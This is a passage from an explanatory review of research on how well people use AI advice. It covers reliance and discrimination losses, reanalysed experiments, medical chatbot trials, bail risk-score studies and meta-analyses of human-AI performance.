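The share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI is her reliance level, here 70%. An ideal user held to that level would follow the AI on all 50 sharp images and then, reluctantly, on 20 blurred ones. She would get 45 right on the sharp images and 27 on the blurred ones, so $R^m$ is 72. The two losses are shares of the possible gain from choosing well, which is $R - R_\varnothing$, or 20 cases:

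$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R-R^m}{R-R_\varnothing} = \frac{80-72}{20} = 0.4,$$

$$\text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m-B}{R-R_\varnothing} = \frac{72-54}{20} = 0.9.$$

The losses add up to 1.3. A total above 1 means the person does worse than the baseline, and a total below 1 means complementarity. Someone who followed the AI on 45 sharp images and 25 blurred ones would have the same reliance level but would get 66 images right. Their discrimination loss would be 0.3 and their total 0.7.

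The ideal user follows the AI half the time, so by this definition the person in the example over-relies on it. It would be a mistake to conclude that she should follow it less:

| Reliance level | Correct if she cannot tell the cases apart | Correct if she chooses the cases perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 40 |
| 30% | 46 | 64 |
| 50% | 50 | 80 |
| 70% | 54 | 72 |
| 100% | 60 | 60 |

If a trainer persuaded her to follow the AI only half the time, her score would fall from 54 to 50. Until she learns to treat blurred images differently, she should follow the AI every time. The reliance loss of 0.4 is how much somebody who chose the cases perfectly would lose by following the AI as often as she does, so it is a poor guide to what would help her now. Guo and colleagues recognise part of this problem, warning that a measure to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

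### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied their method to three well-known experiments. In the first, from 2019, Lai and Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw an explanation or a statement of how accurate the AI was. People did best and followed the AI most when they saw the accuracy statement.

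The reanalysis found that the AI alone scored higher than people using it under almost every condition. The benchmark was only slightly above the AI's own score, so even an ideal user would have gained little from the people's answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was a poor test of complementarity. They also found that discrimination loss was smaller among people who saw the AI's accuracy than among those who saw the words it had relied on, although reliance losses were similar. They suggest that the accuracy figure helped people tell when the AI's answer was better than their own, but the figure was the same for every review, so it is hard to see how. Because the losses are measured as shares of a very small possible gain, small differences in score also become large differences in loss.

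The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues in 2021, was a fairer test because the researchers chose an AI about as accurate as the participants. The reanalysis covers the part in which people answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Participants saw the AI's answer with no explanation or with one of three kinds of explanation. In all four groups, people with the AI scored higher than the AI alone and people alone, but explanations didn't improve their scores. Explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected the explanations caused over-reliance.

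Guo and colleagues agree that people followed the AI more often than an ideal user would have, but this accounted for very little of the loss. People captured only a small part of the possible gain, and nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell the AI's doubtful answers from its reliable ones. If this is right, participants needed help telling those answers apart, and making them more sceptical in general would have achieved almost nothing.

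The method partly explains why the reliance loss was so small. An ideal user who has to follow the AI too often starts with the cases where its answer is only slightly less likely to be right than hers, so following it moderately too often does little harm. Real people don't choose the extra cases so carefully, and the method counts the resulting harm as discrimination loss. Still, the result shows that people could have done much better by following the AI just as often but choosing the cases well.

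In the third experiment, also from 2021, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton asked online participants to estimate how likely defendants were to be rearrested and to predict whether they would be. One group saw the AI's assessment from the start, while the other answered before seeing it and could then revise. The researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. When Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the data, they found that the group that answered first had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought people closer to the right level of reliance without helping them tell which advice to take.

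Guo and colleagues also conclude that people were better at giving probabilities than yes-or-no predictions, but the scoring makes this comparison unreliable. Both kinds of answer received a score of $1-(a-\theta)^2$, where $a$ is the answer and $\theta$ is 1 for a rearrest and 0 otherwise. A participant who correctly believes that the chance of rearrest is 70% can expect a score of 0.79 for giving that probability but only 0.70 for answering "yes", even though she knows the same thing in both cases. A second comparison is more reliable. The AI's help raised scores above those of people alone for probabilities but not for yes-or-no predictions.

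### How to estimate the ideal user's score

In a real experiment, researchers have to use the results to estimate figures like the AI's 90% accuracy on sharp images. If every case is different, as hotel reviews are, they have no repeated cases from which to calculate a rate.

One approach is to treat the experiment's results as the whole truth, which in effect gives the ideal user the correct answers. In the example, she would get all 100 disagreements right instead of 80, and at a reliance level of 70% she would get 90 instead of 72. The person's discrimination loss would double from 18 cases to 36, half of them due to unavoidable bad luck. The possible gain would double too, so the ratio of loss to possible gain would stay at 0.9 and the error wouldn't show in it. This overfitting makes the estimate an upper bound.

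To get a lower bound on the ideal user's score, Guo and colleagues let an algorithm sort similar cases into groups and find the better adviser for each group. The ideal user could sort the cases the same way, so her true score should be at least this high. Using more groups captures more of the real differences but eventually fits chance patterns, so they choose the number of groups by checking the results on data they have set aside. Their main results use the upper bound, but when they repeated the analysis with the groups, discrimination loss was still the main problem in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

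The benchmark also assumes that the user must pick one of two answers. This suits yes-or-no questions but not probabilities, where the right answer can be more extreme than either recommendation. Even when the answers aren't probabilities, people can think of a third. In Gor and colleagues' trivia tournament, the human team or one of its two AI agents began with the right answer to 81.2% of the bonus questions. A team that always chose the right answer when it was available would have scored 81.2%, but the teams scored 81.7%. They sometimes chose a wrong answer over a right one, but in 5.5% of cases they found the right answer after the team and both agents had started with wrong ones.

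Discrimination loss may occur because people misjudge how likely the AI is to be right in a given case, or how likely they are to be right themselves. The method can't separate these two causes.

### Finding the information people leave unused

Knowing that people follow the AI on the wrong cases doesn't tell a designer what they are missing. In 2025, Guo and colleagues published a method for finding out. It assumes that any information people use must show up in their decisions. If people look at the thermometer before deciding whether to take an umbrella, their decisions will vary with the temperature, and someone who knows the decisions will learn less from the thermometer. For a signal $V$ and people's decisions $D$, the unused value is

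$$R(D,V) - R(D),$$

where $R$ is now the score of an ideal user who knows only what is in the brackets. To estimate it, researchers train one program to predict the truth from people's decisions alone and another to predict it from the decisions and the signal. They then compare the scores of the best decisions based on each prediction.

Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and unaided judgements contained about 15%. The judgements of people who had seen the AI's predictions contained only about 30%, so even someone who interpreted them perfectly could have recovered less than half the value of the predictions. Guo and colleagues also found that people made less use of flickering faces than the AI did, and more use of whether the video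 showed someone with dark skin.

This method measures the information contained in people's decisions, which can differ from how good the decisions are. Someone who always did the opposite of what a perfect adviser recommended would get everything wrong, but her decisions would contain all of the adviser's information, so the method would show no unused information. It works well for finding clues that people overlook, but it can miss errors in how they act on the clues they notice.

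An online experiment tested whether showing people the missing information helps. The 421 participants each guessed the prices of 12 houses from six features, two of which were labeled only "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that people couldn't interpret them. They then saw an AI's estimate and revised their guesses. One AI used all six features, and the other used only the four that people understood. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data to make the two about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. Some participants also saw how much each feature had raised or lowered the AI's estimate, and some of these saw highlighting on the features that gave the AI information people lacked.

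With the first AI, people's average error fell by 6.9 percentage points when they saw the highlighting, 5.9 with the ordinary explanation and 6.0 with no explanation. With the second AI and the highlighting, it fell by 5.3 points. Averaged over all the displays, the first AI reduced error slightly more, by 6.2 points compared with 6.0 for the second. But if the groups were of similar size, these averages imply that without highlighting the second AI reduced error by about 6.3 points, which is more than the first AI did. The first AI's extra information apparently didn't help people until the display drew attention to it. The second AI had little to add, and highlighting its information seems to have made people's revisions worse.

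Unused information isn't always worth pointing out. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) studied the opposite case, in which a radiologist knows something the AI doesn't. They combined an AI's predictions for chest X-rays with five radiologists' readings for five conditions, giving 25 reader-condition pairs. With a treatment threshold of 50%, the readings that improved the predictions most also tended to improve decisions most. They then raised the threshold to five sixths, as if needless treatment were five times as bad as a missed disease. In 18 of the 25 pairs, the radiologist's reading no longer had any estimated value for the decision, although it improved the predictions as much as before. Even among the cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed most, adding the reading would have left the decision unchanged 97% of the time.

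The same caution applies to the deepfake figures, because Guo and colleagues scored probabilities rather than decisions. Some of the value that people left unused might not have changed any verdict of "real" or "fake".

### Showing more of the AI's reasoning

If people can't tell which advice to trust, an obvious remedy is to show them more of the basis for it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tried this with 240 people who had experience of buying or assessing used cars. Participants judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 had judged each listing three separate times, once from the photographs, once from the technical details and once from both. Every participant saw the combined judgement. Some also saw the other two, some also saw written explanations, and some saw everything. The researchers chose the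 listings so that the combined judgement was right for exactly 75% of them.

Accuracy rose from 61.8% with the plainest display to 66.9% with the fullest. To see why, it helps to separate how well people tell good advice from bad and how readily they overrule it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) does this with signal detection theory, which treats checking an AI's work as a search for errors. Let $H$ be the share of wrong recommendations that people overrule and $F$ the share of right ones that they overrule. Then

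$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac12\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right],$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The sensitivity $d'$ is zero for someone who overrules right and wrong advice equally often. The criterion $c$ is higher for someone who is more reluctant to overrule. Applied to the car experiment, the formulas give these results:

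| Display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overruled | Sensitivity $d'$ | Criterion $c$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined judgement only | 68% | 44% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 61.8% |
| With separate judgements | 72% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.47 | 63.1% |
| With explanation | 72% | 40% | 0.33 | 0.42 | 63.9% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 66.9% |

The fuller displays mainly made people more reluctant to overrule the AI. People's ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, measured by $d'$, hardly changed. Given one right and one wrong recommendation, a person with a $d'$ of 0.31 would pick the right one 59% of the time, and a person with a $d'$ of 0.38 would pick it 61% of the time. Accuracy rose because the AI was usually right, and participants who always copied it would have reached 75%. With an AI less accurate than its users, the same displays would probably have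 lowered accuracy.

Participants never recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's, so these figures include cases in which they would have given the same answer without it. The figures show how closely the final answers matched the AI's mistakes, but the reliance level, as Guo and colleagues define it, is unknown.

Showing people the two separate judgements made almost no difference when the judgements conflicted. For listings where they agreed, people followed right advice more often (80% of the time, up from 71%) but overruled wrong advice less often (25%, down from 37.5%). The researchers had set the AI to be right 75% of the time in both situations, so agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right. People seem to have treated two answers from one model as two opinions, which is much like counting the same evidence twice. The experiment can't show whether people would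 use conflicts that did predict errors, because these conflicts didn't and nobody told participants when they were wrong.

Trivia players also relied heavily on agreement, but their agents had been built by different people, which made agreement between them better evidence. Gor and colleagues found that agreement was the most common reason for revising an answer, accounting for 55% of revisions. Teams switched to the right answer 82% of the time when both agents gave it, but 45% of the time when one did. When one agent was right and the other repeated the team's mistake, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time.

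The best signs that an AI's answer was right were that its explanation showed coherent reasoning and an understanding of the question, but players were swayed more by quotations and by wording that resembled the question. One useful feature that did influence them was whether the explanation pointed to specific clues in the question.

Players did learn, however. When their two agents disagreed, the rate at which they picked the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. The questions changed from round to round, so practice may not explain all of the improvement. But these were experienced players who could see the results of their choices and compare the agents over many questions, which the car buyers could not do.

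### Is the main problem too much reliance, too little or poor discrimination?

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, pooling ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The pool includes data from all three research teams whose data Guo and colleagues reanalysed. People's first answers differed from the AI's in about a third of cases, and the AI was right in about 62% of those. People adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong.

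Their reliance level was therefore about 29%. Out of 100 disagreements, they ended up right in about 52, while always following the AI would have made them right in 62. Their sensitivity was low, with a $d'$ of 0.43. If we make the usual assumption that people's impressions of right and wrong advice follow bell curves of the same width, the best they could have done with that sensitivity was to follow the AI in about 87% of disagreements, which would have made them right in 63.

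By this estimate, people would have gotten about 11 more cases right in every 100 disagreements if they had followed the AI more, but they would have barely outperformed the AI alone. They could have done better than that only by better distinguishing the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. These data don't show how much better, because that depends on what an ideal user could have known. Berger and colleagues blame both poor discrimination and too little use of advice.

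In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a simple test that doesn't require estimating an ideal user's score. It applies to yes-or-no questions when people keep any answer they share with the AI. People with the AI then beat the AI alone if they are right in more than half of the cases where they overrule it, because their answers differ from the AI's only in those cases. For the same reason, they beat people alone if they are right in more than half of the cases where they switch to the AI's answer. In Berger and colleagues' data, people were right in about 43% of the cases where they overruled the AI and 73% of those where they switched, so they did better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone.

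Campagner and colleagues also report counts from seven medical studies in which clinicians answered first and then saw an AI's answer. These show what happened when the two disagreed:

| Task | AI right | AI followed | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Final accuracy, against the better of human and AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 56% | 13% | 16% | 9% | 77% against 80% |
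| Heart tracings | 68% | 32% | 41% | 14% | 66% against 70% |
| Gut bleeding | 68% | 30% | 37% | 15% | 78% against 83% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 57% | 26% | 34% | 15% | 80% against 81% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 45% | 27% | 34% | 22% | 84% against 83% |
| Colorectal lesions | 42% | 53% | 77% | 36% | 80% against 77% |
| Spinal X-rays | 48% | 44% | 81% | 10% | 88% against 79% |

In the first four studies, clinicians with the AI did worse than the AI alone. They overruled it in at least two thirds of disagreements, although it was usually right, so they did so too often and in the wrong cases. This is evidence against the explanation given by Campagner and colleagues, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

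The two largest gains came in the studies where clinicians were best at telling right advice from wrong, one on colorectal lesions and the other on spinal X-rays. These were also the only two studies that used a real AI; in the others, researchers simulated one. A real system's mistakes may be easier to recognise, for instance because they occur on images that look unusual, whereas a simulated system's mistakes may have no visible cause. Two studies are too few to establish this, but if it is true, researchers in many experiments have blamed participants for failing to tell right advice from wrong when the task was impossible.

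*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that amateurs judging art and professionals judging skin conditions showed almost no ability to tell right advice from wrong. On average, the amateurs adopted 31% of the right advice that contradicted them and gave up their own right answer in 33% of the cases where the AI was wrong. For the professionals, the figures were 10% and 15%. Amateurs who best resisted wrong advice also tended to do worse when the advice was right. Their resistance came largely from a general habit of ignoring the AI, so a test that used only wrong advice would have made the participants who ignored it most look the most skilled.

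Over-reliance is the least supported candidate for the main problem in these data, partly because much of the evidence for it is the misleading count of accepted wrong advice. But the data probably understate it. Researchers usually measure how people respond to disagreement by asking them to answer first, as 20 of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis did. People tend to defend an answer once they have given it, but many users of AI never form one. The trivia players took an AI's answer 96% of the time when they had no answer or little confidence in their own, and the AI was right in 73% of those cases.

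For people who start with their own view, relying on the AI too little is often the more urgent problem. The clinicians reading knee scans followed the AI in 13% of disagreements, and could have raised their accuracy by three percentage points by always copying it. But copying would only match the AI's 80% accuracy, so the more fundamental problem is that they are poor at telling when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

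## How large the loss is in medicine, courts and other work

The collaboration loss of the clinicians who read knee scans may be larger than three percentage points, because an ideal user with both the clinicians' knowledge and the AI's recommendations might have done better than the AI. Few studies estimate how well an ideal user would have done. Most compare people who have an AI's help with people who don't, or with the better of the person and the AI working alone.

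Three invented studies show why neither comparison measures the loss:

| | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Ideal user | Against person alone | Against the better of the two | Collaboration loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study A | 70% | 80% | 75% | 80% | +5 | −5 | 5 |
| Study B | 70% | 80% | 75% | 95% | +5 | −5 | 20 |
| Study C | 70% | 80% | 83% | 95% | +13 | +3 | 12 |

In study A, the person knows nothing that the AI doesn't, so she can do no better than copy it. In study B, she knows a great deal that the AI doesn't but makes little use of it. Both studies would report the same results, although the loss is four times as large in B. Study C would report complementarity, even though its participant loses more than the one in A.

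The comparison with the better of the two is really a difference between two quantities:

$$\text{result} - \text{better alone} = (\text{ideal} - \text{better alone}) - (\text{ideal} - \text{result}).$$

The first bracket is what the person and the AI could gain by combining what they know, and the second is the collaboration loss. A negative result can therefore mean that they had little to add to each other, that the person used the AI badly, or both. Only a negative result sets a minimum for the loss, since an ideal user could always copy whichever of the two is better.

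Researchers who directly estimated ideal use of AI found losses of very different sizes. In the radiology experiment, ideal use would have cut the error by about a third, but the radiologists gained nothing on average. The fact-checkers were only about 2 percentage points less accurate than they would have been with ideal use.

### Averages over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known summary of this research. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, nearly all from before chatbots were in wide use. To compare results across tasks, it divides each difference in performance by the standard deviation of the scores.

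| Comparison | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| – in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| – in creation tasks | +0.19 |
| – where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| – where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

In decision tasks, people choose from a fixed set of options, and in creation tasks they produce open-ended work such as a text or an image. Only 34 of the results came from creation tasks, too few to rule out an average effect of zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is unlikely to be due to chance.

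By the argument above, the −0.23 implies an average collaboration loss of at least about a quarter of a standard deviation. The true minimum is probably a little lower, because researchers who pick whichever party scored higher will sometimes pick one that scored well by luck.

The last two rows may differ because people who are good at a task know better when to trust themselves, as Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but the same split would appear if everyone used AI equally well. Suppose an ideal user would be right 90% of the time, and people always achieve half of the possible improvement on their own score. People who are right 80% of the time alone, working with an AI that scores 70%, would reach 85%, a gain of 5 points over the better of the two. People who are right 60% of the time alone, working with an AI that scores 80%, would reach 75%, which is 5 points below the AI alone.

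One set of experiments in the review makes the point with real figures. The researchers used the same design, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI's help raised accuracy by 14 points on the reviews and 9 on the birds, though only the bird task counts as a success by the stricter comparison. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, at least one of the two was right on 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds, so someone who had to choose between their answers could have lost at most 19 points on the reviews and 5 on the birds. The loss on the reviews was at least 4 points and may well have been close to that, since Guo and colleagues found in another hotel-review experiment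 that even an ideal user would hardly have beaten the AI. The two groups may therefore have used the AI about equally well. Their results differ because people had some knowledge of birds that the AI lacked, but can barely tell a fake review from a real one.

The shortfall also appears in an analysis that is newer and much larger than the 2024 review. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI and almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 review found no overall effect in either direction in its experiments from 2022 and 2023, which had made it look as though the shortfall might be disappearing.

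AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a test of the AI alone, which is a more serious limitation. The rest can show that AI helped, but they can't establish even a minimum for the loss. Experiments that test the AI alone may also be unusual in other ways, so the −0.35 is a less reliable estimate for ordinary use than the +0.53.

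### Patients and chatbots

An average of this kind hides how large the loss can get. In a randomised trial led from Oxford, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 members of the British public to work out what was wrong with the patient in a written medical scenario and what the patient should do, such as call an ambulance or see a family doctor. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, which was mostly a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) gives the results:

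| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group. They were worse at identifying the condition, which the control group did correctly more than 40% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

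The participants could have given the models everything in the scenario, so an ideal user would have done at least as well as the models alone. The loss was therefore at least 60 percentage points for identifying the condition. For choosing what to do, it was at least 12 points, a lower minimum because the models themselves were poor at this. The second figure matters more to patients, because knowing the name of a disease helps them mainly if it changes what they do next.

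About half of the mistakes seemed to come from users leaving out important details, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Users failed to identify the condition in about 65 out of every 100 cases, so omissions would account for roughly 33 of these failures. The models would have got another 5 wrong even with the full scenario. In the remaining 27 or so, either the model must have given a misleading answer in conversation, or the user must have misread or ignored a correct one. This split is rough because the researchers read only 30 of the conversations closely.

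The chatbots often mixed good and poor recommendations in one reply, and users couldn't tell which was which, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). Users who ignored a correct diagnosis therefore weren't always careless. They faced the same problem as people who follow an AI on the wrong cases, but within a single reply instead of across separate cases.

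The omissions are a different kind of error, because a flag or a risk score is already fixed when a person sees it, while in a conversation the person's own words help determine the AI's advice. Two participants were given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. One told GPT-4o that the worst headache ever had come on suddenly, and it advised seeking help at once. The other described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light, and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room. The second user had left out the sudden onset, the most telling detail, though a good doctor would have asked about it.

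Someone without medical training can hardly know which details matter, and a small experiment suggests that the problem is general. *LexPilot* (2026) had eight law students and eight other students read the facts of a real civil case for two minutes, then write to a legal assistant from memory. Their messages were similar in length, but the law students included 86.6% of the details that mattered to the dispute, while the others included 68.1%.

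Doctors close this gap by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which doctors diagnosed 80 new outpatients from the referral letter and the patient's history alone, and their diagnosis matched the final one in 66 cases. The paper argues that tests on ready-made cases leave out this history-taking. The 94.9% is therefore a fair standard for Bean and colleagues' participants, who held a description written by doctors, but probably too high for real patients, who have to describe their own condition.

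The trial used models from late 2024, which are far behind today's. OpenAI told reporters that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the earlier version. Users should therefore leave out less information, but this won't help those who can't pick out the good advice in a reply.

### Physicians

Physicians also gained little from AI in an early trial, even though they know which details matter. In 2024, Goh and colleagues had 50 US physicians work through written cases. Half of the physicians used GPT-4, and the other half used only their usual resources. The median scores were 76% and 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers had prepared, scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. By this comparison, the physicians with GPT-4 achieved at most about an eighth of the available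 improvement.

Later trials have found clear gains. In a trial by Everett and colleagues, an assistant built on GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by 7 to 10 points. Dermatology physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues gained about 12 points but would have gained 17 by always copying their AI, so they achieved at most 70% of the possible improvement. The AI's error rate in Chanda's experiment was close to its natural one, since it was right on 86.4% of the full set of questions from which the researchers drew their sample. That makes the experiment a better guide to the loss in ordinary use than trials with planted errors.

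Whether people had to decide what to ask the AI may explain much of the change. Physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial had to do this with a general chatbot, as did members of the public in the Oxford-led trial. In the two later trials, the AI worked on the whole case or question, and the physicians only had to judge its answer. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying that feature alone, and the trials also used different models and tasks.

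### Bail decisions

US judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial often receive a recommendation based on a risk score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of one such score, the Public Safety Assessment, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The score uses nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal record to rate the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. The judge either releases the defendant on a signature alone or demands cash bail. In a random half of 1,891 cases, the judge saw the score and its recommendation.

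Mistakes here are hard to measure because nobody can observe how a defendant given cash bail would have behaved if released on a signature. Randomly assigning whether judges see the score still lets researchers measure how it changes the number of mistakes. Suppose that, out of 100 defendants in each group, judges without the score release 60 who behave well and 15 who don't, while judges with the score release 59 who behave well and 13 who don't. Judges with the score make two fewer wrongful releases. Both groups should contain the same number of defendants who would behave well, so releasing one fewer of them means needlessly demanding cash bail from one more. Overall, the score reduces mistakes by one, even though the total number of needless demands is unknown.

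In the actual trial, seeing the score changed some of the judges' decisions but made no clear difference to their rate of mistakes. Their decisions differed from its recommendation in 30% of cases when they couldn't see it and in about 25% when they could, a net drop in disagreements of less than a fifth.

A lack of improvement could mean that the judges misused the score or that it could not have helped them much. Ben-Michael and colleagues provide some evidence for the second explanation. They found that the best rule for when to show judges the score would prevent only one mistake in 100 cases compared with never showing it. The best rule for when to follow the recommendation automatically would prevent 4 in 1,000. Neither figure estimates how much ideal use of the score would help. The first depends on how real judges responded to the score, and the second assumes the worst about defendants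 whose behaviour nobody could observe. Neither allows for someone combining the score with what the judge knows about each defendant.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who always saw an algorithm's recommendation. Across 37,855 cases, the judges overruled 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, for example, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who differs from the algorithm only in being stricter or more lenient will match it in this comparison, so one who does worse has detained the wrong people, an error much like discrimination loss.

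On average, the misconduct rate among defendants whom judges released was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than random selection.

The second of these figures is hard to believe, and it depends on an extrapolation. Defendants in this city are assigned to judges almost at random, so the more lenient judges' results show roughly what happens as the release rate approaches 100%. Extending a straight line through the judges' results gives a misconduct rate of 14.7% if everyone were released, compared with the actual rate of 15.9% among released defendants. Since judges released 83% of defendants, this implies that the detained defendants would have misbehaved only about 9% of the time, though the margin of error is wide. If even the most lenient judges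 detain the few most dangerous defendants, the straight line will underestimate the risk.

Without extrapolation, the data are consistent with anywhere from none to 98% of the judges doing worse than the algorithm. But Angelova and colleagues got similar results with a curved line, and with a method that extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and set limits for the rest. It therefore seems fairly safe to conclude that most judges did worse than the algorithm. The comparison with chance is much less certain.

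The collaboration loss is at least 2.4 points, since an ideal user could have released the same defendants as the algorithm. A tenth of the judges did better than the algorithm, so judges evidently have useful information that it lacks, and the true loss must be larger. The study can't show whether the algorithm helped, because every judge in it had the algorithm.

A difference in strictness may help explain why the two studies seem to disagree about whether judges or algorithms are better. In Dane County, the score alone did worse than the judges, but it was also much harsher. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges who hadn't seen it required it in 25%. A harsher rule leads to more unnecessary bail even if it ranks defendants by risk just as well. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by holding the release rate fixed, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues took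 the recommendations as they were. The tools and the judges also differed between the studies, so strictness may not explain everything.

A recommendation can influence judges without making them more accurate. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) studied a period when Kentucky judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges who face re-election follow recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of the field, concludes that such tools have so far had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

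### Why some judges overrule well

Luck alone does not explain why a tenth of judges beat the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance. The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also had similar years of experience, but were less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

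The better and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and overreacted to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which a defendant on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable effect on misconduct.

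These findings come from comparisons between small groups of judges, and the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to place each judge in a group reliably. Still, the findings show why a single rule about overruling recommendations would suit some judges badly. A ban on overruling would prevent many mistakes by the majority of judges, but it would also discard the information that the best judges add.

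### A clear gain from conversation

Talking to an AI went badly for the public in the medical trial, but it helped the online workers in ChatBench a lot. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 11,008 answers from 667 of these workers. Adjusting for question difficulty, it estimates that GPT-4o raised accuracy by 24 percentage points and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B by 16. Llama helped this much even though it was right only 39% of the time on its own, compared with 55.5% for people working alone.

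It is less clear whether people working with GPT-4o also beat GPT-4o alone. Riedl and Weidmann conclude that they did, and put GPT-4o's score alone at 71%. Kong and colleagues put it at 88%, which is higher than the score of the people it helped. The result depends on which answers researchers count and how they test the model alone. Both analyses show the large gain over people working alone.

To see what difference conversation makes, Riedl and Weidmann applied the same methods to the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, in which the AI gave advice and people couldn't reply. In those experiments, people did worse than they would have alone on every question the AI got wrong. In ChatBench, where people could converse with the AI, its help roughly doubled their odds of a right answer even on questions it couldn't solve alone.

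The first of these results isn't evidence of misuse, since even an ideal user will follow a good AI's wrong advice when nothing shows that it's wrong. Riedl and Weidmann find that people with one-way advice achieved only 21–38% of the possible gain, but this overstates the loss for a similar reason. They measure the possible gain by assuming a user who picks the right answer whenever either the person or the AI has it, which even an ideal user can't always do.

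The second result is more informative. An AI that reaches the wrong answer may still supply the right formula, and a user who can ask about each step may notice where it went wrong. Conversation would then make the AI's help more valuable as well as improve how people use it. But part of the effect may come from how questions are worded, since a model that fails a question when tested alone may solve it when someone phrases it differently.

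The contrast with the medical trial suggests that a gain like this depends on complete questions and answers that users can check. The ChatBench questions were short and complete, so users couldn't easily leave out the decisive fact. Users could also check many of the answers by working through the steps, which members of the public in the medical trial couldn't do with a diagnosis.

The gain was largest for people who did worst alone, and AI narrowed the gap between strong and weak solvers by about 59%. But people who were equally good alone differed in how well they did with the AI. Riedl and Weidmann estimated each person's solo ability and ability with AI separately, and found that solo ability leaves at least 38% of the variation in ability with AI unexplained.

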